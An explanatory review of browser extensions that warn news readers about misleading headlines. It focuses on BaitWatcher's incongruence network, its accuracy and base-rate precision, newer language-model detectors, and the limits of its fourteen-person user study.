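# Browser tools that warn news readers about misleading content before they click, and what user studies show

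## What these tools do and how their effects are measured

A news-warning extension is a program that readers add to their web browser. It places a score, badge or notice beside headlines to help them judge an article before opening it. Some extensions show how well a headline matches its article. Others show a rating of the publisher, a fact-checker's finding, a chatbot's verdict or the opinion of other readers. Studies have tested whether this information changes what people click on, believe or share, but the strength of their evidence varies a lot.

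A reader on the front page of a news portal might see thirty or so headlines, most of them with a photograph and the publisher's name. The reader can see that a headline is breathless, may recognise the publisher, and can compare a claim with what they already know, but can't check whether the article supports the headline without opening it. *BaitWatcher* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a paper about an extension of the same name, calls a mismatch between headline and article "almost impossible" to detect before the click. A program can fetch the article through the link, compare it with the headline and return a result while the reader is still deciding.

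*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had forwarded around 75% of the links without clicking on them. Some of those people may have read the story elsewhere, but presumably most shared it because of the headline.

A program that reads only the headline can be misled by its wording, just as a reader can. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, gave four Chinese language models the same news events under differently worded headlines. Emotional wording raised the models' ratings of an event's severity by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the article text reduced this bias by 54 to 80%. So it matters whether a tool reads the article, and clickbait detectors often do not.

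### Four faults that a warning may concern

"Misleading" covers at least four different faults, and a tool built to find one of them may be useless for the rest.

An incongruent headline makes a claim that is unrelated to the article beneath it or contradicts it. Park and colleagues give the example of "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga" above an advertisement for a beginners' yoga course. The publisher is not always responsible. In late 2025 Google tested AI-written headlines in Discover, its personalised news feed. The technology site The Decoder reported that Discover showed the headline "Steam Machine price revealed" for a story in which Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect console prices for the Steam Machine, Valve's gaming computer. According to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026), Google decided in January 2026 to keep AI headlines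 for stories on trending topics.

In a milder version of this fault, nothing in the headline is wrong but something important is missing. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a headline and picture that present a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while much of the article concerns public worry about overly aggressive operations against ordinary immigrants. The headline and article do not contradict each other, so a narrow definition of incongruence would miss the case.

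Clickbait is a headline worded to provoke a click, whether or not the article bears it out. PC Gamer once opened a headline with the quotation "Child labor is unbeatable", and the rest of the headline explained that players of the video game Baldur's Gate 3 had found a way to build an army of unkillable children. The opening is arguably bait, but anyone who clicks gets the story they expected, and Park and colleagues allow that clickbait may be acceptable in such cases. Google replaced the headline with "BG3 players exploit children", as Android Authority also reported. The shorter version is misleading because anyone who does not recognise the abbreviation will take it for an accusation about real children.

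A headline can match its article and still make a false claim. Suppose a headline states that garlic cures COVID-19, and the article makes the same claim. A model that produces an incongruence score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a headline does not match its article, should give this headline a score near zero. To catch the error, someone has to check the claim against evidence from outside the page.

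Lastly, the fault may lie with the publisher. A source rating applies to an entire outlet and appears beside every article it publishes. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, gave Gateway Pundit a red shield for unreliability, according to a test of NewsGuard's browser extension, *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022). Such a rating may not fit an individual article, since an outlet with a red shield can report a football score correctly and a careful newspaper can put a bad headline on a good story. A source rating does not help with the Steam Machine headline, because Ars Technica did not write it.

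### Where the signal comes from and where it appears

How much of the web a tool can cover depends largely on where its warnings come from. A model can quickly score every headline on a page. Staff who rate whole sites work more slowly, but one rating covers thousands of articles. Fact-checkers examine single claims, usually after they have begun to circulate, so most headlines never get a fact-check label (a notice on one item that fact-checkers dispute it or found it false). Other readers can also provide warnings by marking headlines they have checked, if enough of them take part.

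Chatbots are a more recent source of warnings. In an experiment reported in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility. Some tools combine sources. The extension in *Verify as You Go* (2026) offers a language model's verdict, a discussion area for readers and updates from fact-checkers, whereas several older extensions only compare the page with a list of known fake-news sites.

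*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) reviews 33 publications on news indicators and sorts the designs partly by whether they appear before, during or after reading. On a page of headlines, the usual choices are a small box that opens when the mouse pointer rests on a headline, as in BaitWatcher, or a permanent badge, such as NewsGuard's shield. Both are contextual warnings, meaning notices beside or above content that do not stop the reader. Readers see the box only if they move the pointer to a headline, while the badge is always visible and therefore easy to stop noticing.

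An interstitial warning is a full page that the reader must dismiss before the content opens. Nobody can overlook it, but it interrupts people who have already decided to click. Some tools show their signal only after the article opens, as a label above the text or as highlighted phrases within it. That is too late to affect the click, but it may still affect what the reader believes and shares.

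### Precision, base rate and discernment

To judge how often a warning is right, readers need to know the tool's precision, the share of flagged headlines that really are misleading. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all headlines that are misleading.

A detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, depends on the base rate, the share of headlines that are misleading. For example, a detector might catch 90 of every 100 misleading headlines and wrongly flag 5 of every 100 sound ones. If 1% of 10,000 headlines are misleading, it flags 90 of the 100 misleading headlines and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 585 warnings are correct, a precision of about 15%. If 25% are misleading, the same detector flags 2,250 misleading headlines and 375 sound ones, and its precision rises to 86%.

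In the first case the detector classifies about 95% of the headlines correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, calls accuracy on its own "generally an unhelpful metric", partly for this reason. It also reports that e-mail providers regard a spam filter as too aggressive if it wrongly blocks more than roughly 0.1% of legitimate messages. A headline detector that met that standard and caught 90 of every 100 misleading headlines would have a precision of about 90%, even at the 1% base rate.

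The real base rate of misleading content is hard to determine and depends on the type of fault. When Park and colleagues checked random samples of South Korean news articles by hand, they found too few incongruent headlines to evaluate their model on. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports much higher figures for misinformation, about 25% of posts on TikTok and about 12% on YouTube, weighted by how many people saw them. But the sample, described in Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), came from posts on five subjects, including the war in Ukraine and migration, in four EU countries. The 25% figure is therefore not an estimate for everything on TikTok, let alone for headlines on a news portal.

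Deployed systems show the same sensitivity. For *Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (2023), researchers trained a model to find misinformation sites from browser traffic, then checked samples of its output by hand. An estimated 714 of the 915 sites it flagged were misinformation sites when they searched one step out from their starting points in the traffic network, and 961 of 2,046 when they searched two steps out, so precision fell from 78% to 47%. They also cite an earlier system with an estimated precision of 5%, and think its makers probably had no way to handle the rarity of such sites.

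Discernment is the gap between a reader's belief in true items and in false ones, so it describes the reader, whereas precision describes the tool. Suppose people rate headlines for accuracy from 1 to 4, and give true ones 3.0 on average and false ones 2.0, for a discernment of 1.0. If warnings lower the average for false headlines to 1.6 and leave the average for true ones unchanged, discernment rises to 1.4. If the average for true headlines also falls to 2.6, discernment is back at 1.0, and the warnings have only made people more suspicious of news in general. A researcher who measured only belief in false headlines would report a success in both cases.

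These tools risk making readers suspicious of news in general, because readers are already rather sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People told true news from fact-checked false news quite well, with an average gap of 1.12 standard deviations, but they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase acceptance of true news than to reduce acceptance of false news, which is a problem for tools that only give warnings.

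### Kinds of evidence, from interviews to browsing logs

Interviews provide the weakest evidence about real behaviour. Researchers let a few people try a tool and then ask them about it, as Park and colleagues did with fourteen readers. Interviews are good for finding reactions the designers never thought of, but they cannot show how common a reaction is. Because they have no comparison group, they also cannot show what the same people would have clicked on without the tool.

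Ratings of a tool come from more people but only measure whether users like it or think it helps. They may not reflect changes in behaviour. In the NewsGuard test by Aslett and colleagues, 94% of those in the treatment group who installed the extension felt neutral or positive about it, yet the researchers detected no average change in the news participants read. Hinterreiter notes that people who say they notice bias may be no better at finding it, so that study removed the indicators and asked participants to mark the biased words in new texts.

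A survey experiment adds random assignment. People rate headlines in a questionnaire, and chance decides who sees warnings, so a difference between the groups is due to the warnings. In the chatbot experiment above, a typical case, 1,000 participants each rated 21 political headlines with no signal, with labels for the source's political bias, with those labels deliberately reversed, or with ChatGPT's assessment. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, compare research designs, using warning labels as their running example. They rate survey experiments high for control and low for resemblance to real life, since participants mostly report what they would do.

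The mix of headlines is artificial as well. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, a standard set of headlines for such research, is half real and half fake, although its developers acknowledge that people ordinarily see more real news than fake. Readers experience a warning on every second headline differently from one that appears twice a week.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, found that perceived accuracy was the most common, followed by the stated likelihood of sharing. Even a seemingly objective measure such as click-through rate can be ambiguous. In their review, the term refers in one place to how often people click on a warning, where a high figure is good, and in another to how often people go past the warning to the content, where a high figure is bad.

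In a field experiment, people use the tool in their ordinary browsing while software logs the pages they visit. This is the best evidence available on whether warnings change clicks, because the headlines are real and participants don't have to predict their own behaviour. However, Aslett and colleagues could see which pages participants opened but not which headlines and labels they had scrolled past, so they could not directly count how often anyone saw a warning. These experiments also include only people willing to install an extension, who may differ from everybody else.

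Researchers handle that last problem with the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between people offered a tool and people not offered it, whether or not they used it. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a methods guide from a network of social scientists, defines it as the effect of giving someone the opportunity to receive a treatment.

Suppose researchers offer an extension to 1,000 people chosen at random and offer nothing to another 1,000. Half of each group are careful readers who would install it if offered, and who normally open 6 misleading articles a month. The other half would decline, and normally open 14. The group without the offer averages 10. In the group with the offer, the careful readers install the extension and drop to 4 while the rest stay at 14, for an average of 9. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between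 the two group averages, or one fewer misleading article per person per month. Comparing installers with non-installers in the group with the offer would give a difference of 10 articles, but 8 of those reflect how much less the careful readers opened before they had the extension.

One article fewer is the right figure for, say, a library deciding whether to offer the extension to all its users. To estimate the effect on people who installed it, researchers divide that figure by the share who did. Here, 1 divided by 0.5 gives 2 articles fewer, which matches the drop from 6 to 4. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* sets out the assumptions behind this step, including that the offer itself doesn't affect people who decline it. If an invitation that mentions misinformation makes some of them more careful too, the division overstates the extension's effect.

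## BaitWatcher's incongruence score: how it is computed and how often it is right

When a reader points at a headline, BaitWatcher sends the article's address to a server, which fetches the text, runs a neural network on the headline and article together, and returns an incongruence score. *Detecting Incongruity between News Headline and Body Text* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2019), which shares four of BaitWatcher's five authors, described and tested the network a year before the extension came out. Language models have since outperformed it, but the two papers give the data, formulas and error rates in enough detail to work out how much a reader can trust a high score. The main difficulty, that real mismatches are rare, also applies to newer detectors.

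### Training data made by planting paragraphs

Training a network to spot mismatches takes many examples, and no large collection existed. Paying people to label millions of articles would have cost too much, so the researchers created mismatches with a program. They collected nearly everything that South Korean news outlets published between January 2016 and October 2017, over 4 million articles, and removed reporters' names, photographs and other clutter. The program then copied one or more paragraphs from one article into the body of another in a similar news category, leaving the second article's headline unchanged.

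The planted text always made up less than half of the article. The program inserted a single paragraph, several in a row, or several scattered through the article in their original or shuffled order. Untouched articles served as the sound examples. The training set contained 1.7 million articles, half of them altered, with another 100,000 for tuning and 100,000 for testing.

Some of the untouched articles must have had headlines that didn't match their text, and these would train the network to classify mismatches as matches. To try to limit this, Park and colleagues screened articles for advertising phrases and hired people to read 1,000 random items and check their labels.

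The bigger worry is that planted paragraphs show the network articles that contain part of another story, but not headlines that contradict their articles. An example would be "Minister resigns" above a report that the minister has refused to resign, where every paragraph is about the resignation. Park and colleagues rejected existing datasets partly because a headline can be related to its article and still be incongruent, as with their yoga advertisement, but their own planted examples do little to fill that gap.

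Lee, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents*, also point out that inserting paragraphs makes the altered articles longer than the sound ones. A network could score well on such a test partly by treating long articles as suspicious, without comparing anything with the headline.

### How the network turns text into a score

The network is called an attentive hierarchical dual encoder, or AHDE. It encodes the headline and the article separately, turning each into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its content, and then compares the two vectors.

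It first replaces each word with a vector of 300 numbers learned during training. A recurrent neural network then processes each paragraph's words in order, updating a summary vector after each word. The summary after the last word represents the paragraph. A second recurrent network processes the paragraph summaries in both directions, so each paragraph's vector also reflects the paragraphs before and after it. The headline passes through the same two networks as if it were a one-paragraph article.

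The network has two levels because articles are long. The average article in the Korean data has 514 words in about eight paragraphs. A recurrent network that processed it word by word would take 514 steps, and such networks tend to lose information from much earlier steps. With two levels, the network takes about 62 steps within a paragraph and eight across paragraphs.

Next comes attention, which decides how much each paragraph counts. Call the headline's vector h and the vector of paragraph p uₚ. The network gives each paragraph a relevance value:

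sₚ = vᵀ tanh(W₁uₚ + W₂h)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices (grids of numbers) and v is a vector, all learned in training. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and vᵀ means that the network multiplies the result entry by entry with v and adds up the products, which leaves a single number. It then turns these values into weights that add up to 1:

aₚ = exp(sₚ) / Σ exp(s), where the sum Σ runs over all the paragraphs

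If three paragraphs have relevance values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The vector for the whole article, d, is the weighted sum of the paragraph vectors, d = Σ aₚuₚ. The incongruence score compares it with the headline:

score = σ(hᵀMd + b)

M is another learned matrix and b is a learned constant. The term hᵀMd multiplies every number in the headline's vector by every number in the article's vector, weights each product by the matching entry in M, and adds the results. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

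Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. An altered article adds 0.11 to the penalty if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

### The highest-scoring paragraph decides

BaitWatcher doesn't apply this network to the whole article at once. It uses a variant that the researchers call the independent paragraph method, which compares the headline with each paragraph separately. For this they trained the network on 14.2 million pairs of a headline and a single paragraph, and made the mismatched pairs by taking the two from different articles. The two levels move down a step: the network now combines words into sentences and sentences into a paragraph, and attention picks out the sentences that matter. If rₖ is the score of paragraph k in an article with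 n paragraphs, the article's score is

score = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Suppose a headline reads "City council approves new tram line" and the article has three paragraphs. The first describes the vote and scores 0.08. The second gives the route and the cost and scores 0.12. The third invites readers to enter the newspaper's summer photo contest and scores 0.91. The article's score is the highest of the three, 0.91, although the headline is accurate and the first two paragraphs support it. The average would have been 0.37.

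Stray paragraphs like this are common on news sites. BaitWatcher's server uses an open-source program to extract the body text from each page it receives, so if the program mistakenly includes a teaser for another story, the teaser would count as a paragraph too. Long articles are also more likely to trigger false alarms. If the network wrongly gives a high score to 2% of sound paragraphs, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 15% for an article with eight paragraphs and 33% for one with twenty.

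The researchers also tried the average and the minimum, but the maximum worked best. This is unsurprising because the task in their test data was to find a paragraph that didn't belong in an otherwise intact article. The maximum may not be the best rule for real headlines, where the mismatch often runs through the whole text.

### Accuracy and AUROC on the planted test set

The researchers compared AHDE with several other methods on the 100,000 test articles, half of them altered. Two of those methods, a support vector machine and XGBoost, are older machine-learning techniques that use hand-designed measures of similarity between headline and text. The rest are neural networks.

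| Method | Accuracy, whole article | AUROC, whole article | Accuracy, by paragraph | AUROC, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
| XGBoost | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.729 | 0.846 |
| Convolutional encoder (looks at short runs of words) | 0.812 | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.959 |
| Recurrent encoder (word by word, one level) | 0.845 | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.955 |
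| Two levels, with simple word averages at the lower one | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Two levels, no attention | 0.885 | 0.944 | 0.881 | 0.962 |
| AHDE (two levels, with attention) | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.977 |

Accuracy is the share of articles that a method classifies correctly. It depends on the cut-off, the score above which an article counts as incongruent. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on any single cut-off, because the curve plots the share of altered articles caught against the share of sound ones wrongly flagged at every cut-off. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered article scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. BaitWatcher's version of AHDE has an AUROC of 0.977, so it would score the altered article higher about 98 times out of 100.

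For AHDE, scoring by paragraph improved the ranking of articles, as measured by AUROC, but slightly lowered the accuracy, from 0.904 to 0.895. The maximum rule probably raises the scores of sound articles too, so a cut-off that suited the whole-article version now produces a few more false alarms.

Some of this performance may come from article length. A network that scores one paragraph at a time can't use length as the shortcut that Lee and colleagues describe. But altered articles contain more paragraphs, so taking the maximum paragraph score gives them more chances of a high score.

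AHDE's lead also depended on the data. On material from the 2017 Fake News Challenge, a contest in which programs judged how an article relates to a headline, XGBoost got 92.8% right and AHDE only 84.4%, although combining them gave 94.3%. The researchers attribute AHDE's lower score to the contest data, which drew some 50,000 pairs from only 1,683 articles and so gave a neural network little variety to learn from.

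### From the test set to real news

To test the network on real headlines, the researchers collected 232,261 newer, unaltered articles published from January to April 2018. Because random samples contained too few incongruent headlines, they ranked the articles by score and checked the top of the list by hand. All of the top 25 had incongruent headlines, as did 205 of the top 250 (82%). The version that scores the whole article at once did worse at every list length they checked.

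Park and colleagues consider 0.82 high enough for use on real news platforms, and it may be for a list of 250 articles. But those 250 are the network's most confident predictions, about 0.1% of the total, and a browser extension has to score whatever headline the reader points at.

Neither paper reports how often the network is right across the whole range, but the test accuracy allows an estimate. On a test set that is half altered and half sound, accuracy is the average of the hit rate (the share of mismatches caught) and the correct-rejection rate (the share of sound articles left alone). The estimate uses 0.895 for both rates and is based on the generous assumption that the network does as well on real mismatches as on planted ones. The true base rate is unknown, so the base rates below are assumptions too.

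If 1% of 10,000 headlines are misleading, the network flags about 90 of the 100 misleading ones and about 1,040 of the other 9,900, so only 8% of its flags are right. If 5% are misleading, it flags about 448 of the 500 misleading ones and about 998 of the other 9,500, so 31% of its flags are right.

At a 1% base rate, a reader who pointed at all thirty headlines on a front page would see about three high scores, and roughly one page in four would contain a correct one. Under these assumptions, the network flags 105 of every 1,000 sound headlines. It would have to flag fewer than about 9 for most of its flags to be right at that base rate.

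Precision depends on the individual rates, not just their average. A hit rate of 0.85 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.94 also average 0.895, and would give a precision of 12.5% at the 1% base rate. That is better, but still means seven false alarms for every correct flag.

BaitWatcher shows the reader the score itself, which invites a further misreading. A score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance that the headline is misleading. Even if that were true on the test set, where half the articles are altered, it wouldn't be true on a news portal. The correction goes through the odds:

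real odds = score / (1 − score) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

If 1% of headlines are misleading, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A score of 0.99 gives even odds. A headline is therefore more likely than not to be misleading only if its score is above 0.99, and the extension shows readers nothing to indicate this.

A strict threshold avoids most false alarms but misses most incongruent headlines. If 1% of the 232,261 articles had incongruent headlines, flagging only the top 250 would have caught about 9% of the roughly 2,300 cases. If 5% did, it would have caught under 2%. Yoon and colleagues note that an operator can trade precision against coverage by moving the threshold, but readers who install a tool to warn them about bad headlines probably expect it to find more than 9% of them.

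Clickbait is much more common than incongruence. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (*What Makes You CLIC*, 2025) found it in nearly half of the Croatian headlines they analysed, which came from mainstream and fringe outlets over twenty years. If a detector had BaitWatcher's error rates but looked for a problem that common, about nine in ten of its flags would be correct.

Whether the score is right is also partly a matter of opinion. The researchers showed high-scoring articles from two untrustworthy outlets, one conservative and one liberal, to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The workers tended to agree that the headlines were incongruent, but liberal participants found the liberal outlet's headlines less incongruent than the conservative outlet's. Other participants saw little difference between the two outlets.

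### What newer detectors change

Later, similar networks did better, but only when given the same sort of test. Lee and colleagues retested AHDE on Korean articles in which the program swapped entire bodies between two similar stories, which removes the length clue. AHDE got 85.0% right, and the best competitor, a 2022 network that also uses subheadings and picture captions, got 93.7%. When the program instead swapped half of the sentences between two articles, AHDE fell to 78.1% and the 2022 network to 83.1%, while Lee and colleagues' own network reached 91.2%. Their network still had difficulty with articles on medicine, law and accounting, and with text that shifts to a different side of the same issue.

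General-purpose language models don't need planted data, because one can give them a headline and an article and ask whether they match. In an early trial, *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024) tested three chatbots on 60 articles and reported 88% accuracy for ChatGPT-4. But they counted a headline as misleading if at least one of three annotators thought so, and by that standard ChatGPT-4 was right on only 42 of the 60 articles in their breakdown, or 70%. It was right on 37 of the 41 headlines where the annotators all agreed, but flagged only five of the 19 that divided them.

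One of their examples shows why people disagree. The headline is "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer", but the article also reports a cancer warning from the International Agency for Research on Cancer about any drink hotter than 65 degrees Celsius. Someone who read only the headline might switch to equally hot coffee. The whole article is on topic, so a method that looks for a stray paragraph would find little.

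By 2026, language models were good at the kind of task BaitWatcher's network was built for, even in small languages. For *ltzGLUE*, a set of language tests for Luxembourgish, Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 articles from the broadcaster RTL and gave half of them the headline of a similar story published at least 30 days earlier or later. They scored models by F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found and is close to accuracy on a balanced test like this one. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model with no training on the task, scored 88.9. The open model Qwen3-235B scored 86.1, and the best network the researchers trained specially for the task scored 85.6. Scores would presumably be higher with larger and newer models, and in English.

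Developers therefore no longer need 1.7 million doctored articles to build a tool like BaitWatcher. But an F1 of 88.9 on a balanced set does little to solve the base-rate problem. If the model correctly classified 88.9% of both misleading and sound headlines, and 1% of headlines were misleading, its precision would again be about 8%.

The more interesting change is that programs can now look for previews that mislead by leaving out something important. Li and colleagues built a test of 6,000 news previews, each a headline with its picture, half of them misleading in this way. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the previews by a method quite unlike BaitWatcher's. Each model wrote down what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then from the full article, and judged whether the second conclusion overturned the first. The researchers kept only the previews on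 which the models agreed, and human annotators confirmed 94% of the labels. About two thirds of the misleading previews lacked background or conditions, so here too there is usually no stray paragraph to find.

Li and colleagues then tested openly available models on 1,000 of these previews. They report the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate separately, so readers can calculate each model's precision at an assumed base rate.

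| Model | Accuracy on balanced test | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews wrongly flagged | Precision at 1% base rate | Precision at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 42% | 5% | 8% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.86 | 76% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking (reasons at length before answering) | 0.79 | 76% | 19% | 4% | 17% |
| OMGuard (an 8B model that Li and colleagues trained for the task) | 0.86 | 88% | 16% | 5% | 22% |

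OMGuard and Qwen3-VL-235B both have an accuracy of 0.86. OMGuard catches more of the misleading previews, but if 1% of previews were misleading, its flags would be right about a third as often as Qwen3-VL-235B's. False alarms matter more than missed previews in a browser extension for readers. Li and colleagues treat the low hit rates of ordinary models as the main weakness, which may be right for a newsroom that checks its own headlines before publication. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B, which reasons for longer, caught no more misleading previews than the plain version and wrongly flagged almost five times as many sound ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning models' tendency to exaggerate harmless inconsistencies.

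Language models also react to wording. When Zhou and Zhang replaced a neutral verb in a headline with a negative one, four Chinese models rated the headline 0.33 to 1.06 points more misleading on a five-point scale, although the event was the same. Twenty human raters also rated it more misleading, by 0.76 points, so part of the increase may be fair judgement of a slanted headline. If it is bias, outlets with a lively style would get more false alarms. Zhou and Zhang coded 63,926 Chinese headlines and found that 17.2% of those from the regional site Jingchu Net used suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once, compared with 6.8% of those from the state agency Xinhua. Among health headlines, the share was 25.2%.

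Using two detectors can raise the share of flags that are correct. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small network first and a large language model on the difficult cases. Suppose BaitWatcher's network screens 10,000 headlines, 1% of them misleading, and Qwen3-VL-235B then checks the 1,129 that it flags. If the models' errors were independent and the rates above carried over, about 68 misleading and 42 sound headlines would remain flagged, a precision of 62% instead of 8%. In practice the precision would be lower, because an article with a confusing layout or a slanted headline is likely to cause errors in both models.

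## BaitWatcher's interface and its focus group of fourteen readers

BaitWatcher shows readers a number in a small box, without the arithmetic behind it. What they do next depends on when the box appears and how they interpret the number. Park and colleagues built the extension as a proof of concept and tried it out with fourteen people.

### From pointer to score

When a reader hovers over a headline, a tooltip shows the server's score. Newspaper3k extracts the headline and body text automatically, so the extension should work on almost any news site. The network runs on a server because it would slow down the reader's computer.

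The server has to fetch and score the article before the reader clicks. Park and colleagues describe the result as immediate but give no timings, and a reader who clicks quickly may reach the article before the score arrives. Paywalled articles are another likely problem, because the server doesn't have the reader's subscription and may receive and score only the opening lines.

If the reader opens the article, it appears as usual, with a feedback button at the bottom for reporting whether the story matched its headline. The plan was to use these reports as labels to retrain the network periodically. This would give the network examples of real mismatches, which its training data of planted paragraphs lacked.

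But the button only collects opinions from people who opened the article, and they have already seen the score. If the extension works as intended, readers will avoid the headlines it flags, so its false alarms will get fewer corrections than the mismatches it misses. The survey of Mechanical Turk workers also found that readers disagree about incongruence along political lines, so the network could learn the political leanings of the people who press the button most.

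### What the design costs the reader

The first drawback is that the reader has to point at each headline in turn to see its score, and a phone has no mouse pointer. Readers who don't suspect a headline may never check its score. Other tools avoid this problem. *Web plugin to Detect Clickbait in News Articles using RNN and LSTM* (2023) describes an extension that collects the headlines when a reader visits a popular news site and marks each one red or green.

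The second drawback is the loss of privacy. Each time the reader points at a headline, the server receives the address of that article, and it can normally also see the network address of the reader's computer. Whoever runs the server could therefore keep a timed record of the headlines one person pointed at across every news site they visit. A newspaper's publisher can see which of its own articles a reader opened, but BaitWatcher's operator would also see which ones the reader considered and left alone, such as a story about bankruptcy or a particular illness. The feedback button also reveals which articles the reader finished, or at least scrolled to the end of.

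Park and colleagues do not discuss privacy. This omission hardly matters for a laboratory trial, but it would for a public release. The red-and-green plugin also sends headlines to a server, so its operator can tell which front pages a reader visits. But because it sends every headline it finds on the page, the operator can't tell which ones interested the reader. BaitWatcher could also request scores for every link at once, although its server would then have to download and score thirty articles for a front page on which the reader might point at five. An operator could reduce that work by scoring each article once and storing the result for everyone.

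The third drawback is that the reader has to interpret a bare number and correct it for the base rate. Some evidence suggests that people would not do this unaided. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, measured how much people would pay for warning signals of varying quality. When the event was unlikely, people did not lower their offers enough for signals with costlier false alarms. Their behaviour fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses as the same kind of error. This finding may apply to BaitWatcher because incongruent headlines are unlikely and the tool's main weakness is false alarms.

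### Thirty minutes on a news portal

For the user study, Park and colleagues recruited eight men and six women in their twenties from one researcher's institute. All described themselves as moderate to avid news readers, and eight read news online every day. After a short introduction to the extension, each participant spent 30 minutes in a laboratory reading whatever they liked on Naver News, a South Korean portal. The researchers chose a single portal to limit the influence of different outlets on how people judged incongruence.

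Although the paper calls this a focus group, the researchers interviewed the participants one at a time. They asked how often each person read news online, which subjects interested them, how likely they were to read a full story, and whether the incongruence scores affected their choice of articles.

Ten of the fourteen said the scores affected their choice, and four said they did not. One of the four, a woman who mostly read technology and science news, had not seen any alarmingly high scores. At the error rates estimated earlier, someone who pointed at thirty headlines should see about three high scores, most of them false alarms. Perhaps she pointed at only a few headlines, or only a very high score would have alarmed her. The paper doesn't give reasons for the other three.

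The paper makes a small error in reporting participants' reading habits. According to the text, 78.5% of participants, or eleven people, tended not to read full stories, while the table shows ten, or 71.4%. The error doesn't affect the argument, but each person in a group of fourteen accounts for about seven percentage points.

BaitWatcher was meant for people who read headlines and skip the articles. In the same table, seven of the ten readers who did this said the scores affected their choice, as did three of the four who tended to read full stories. These results give no sign that the tool appealed more to its intended users, though a study this small could only have detected a very large difference.

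### Does this make the score "empowering"?

Park and colleagues say their study demonstrated that the score is "empowering" and that the interface will keep readers from clicking on headlines that are probably incongruent. The interviews don't support conclusions that strong.

The figure of ten out of fourteen would be uncertain even if the participants had been a random sample of news readers, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 88%. They were young people from one research institute, and they knew they were trying out the researchers' own invention. After half an hour with a new tool, it is natural to tell its makers that it had some effect.

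Readers' reports that the score affected their choices also don't show that it helped them skip misleading articles and still open sound ones. The interview question covered any influence, including skipping good articles because of false alarms. Under the estimates above, with 1% of headlines misleading, someone who avoided every flagged headline would skip eleven or twelve sound articles for each misleading one.

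The paper reports no clicks, and the study had no control group. The researchers could have gathered much better evidence with little extra work. The server already received a request for every headline a participant pointed at, and the extension could also have recorded which ones the participant then opened. Showing scores for only a random half of the headlines would have let the researchers compare how often the same people opened high-scoring articles with and without the warning.

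Park and colleagues also expect that people will gradually come to trust the network's predictions, which a single session can't test. Such trust isn't clearly desirable, because Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found that readers relied on mistaken labels when deciding which news to trust.

### Readers who clicked because of the warning

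The researchers did not expect high scores to attract readers, but three participants said the scores made them want to inspect the articles BaitWatcher had flagged. A 22-year-old woman said she was at first curious why certain headlines had been labelled, so she clicked on them. A 20-year-old man opened an article to guess why the AI had given its headline such a high score.

All three are among the ten who said that the scores affected their choice. They described at least some clicks that the warning caused, so at most seven of the ten described only being kept away from bad articles. A 26-year-old man said that he stayed away from flagged headlines because of BaitWatcher's warnings, but that he always wondered about the reason for them.

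Three of fourteen is 21%, with a confidence interval from about 8% to 48%, so curiosity could affect anywhere from a small minority to nearly half of readers. The woman's "at first" suggests that it may wear off. Most people would probably open a few flagged articles to see whether a new tool works, which is sensible. Readers who open flagged articles are also the most likely to find false alarms and report them with the feedback button.

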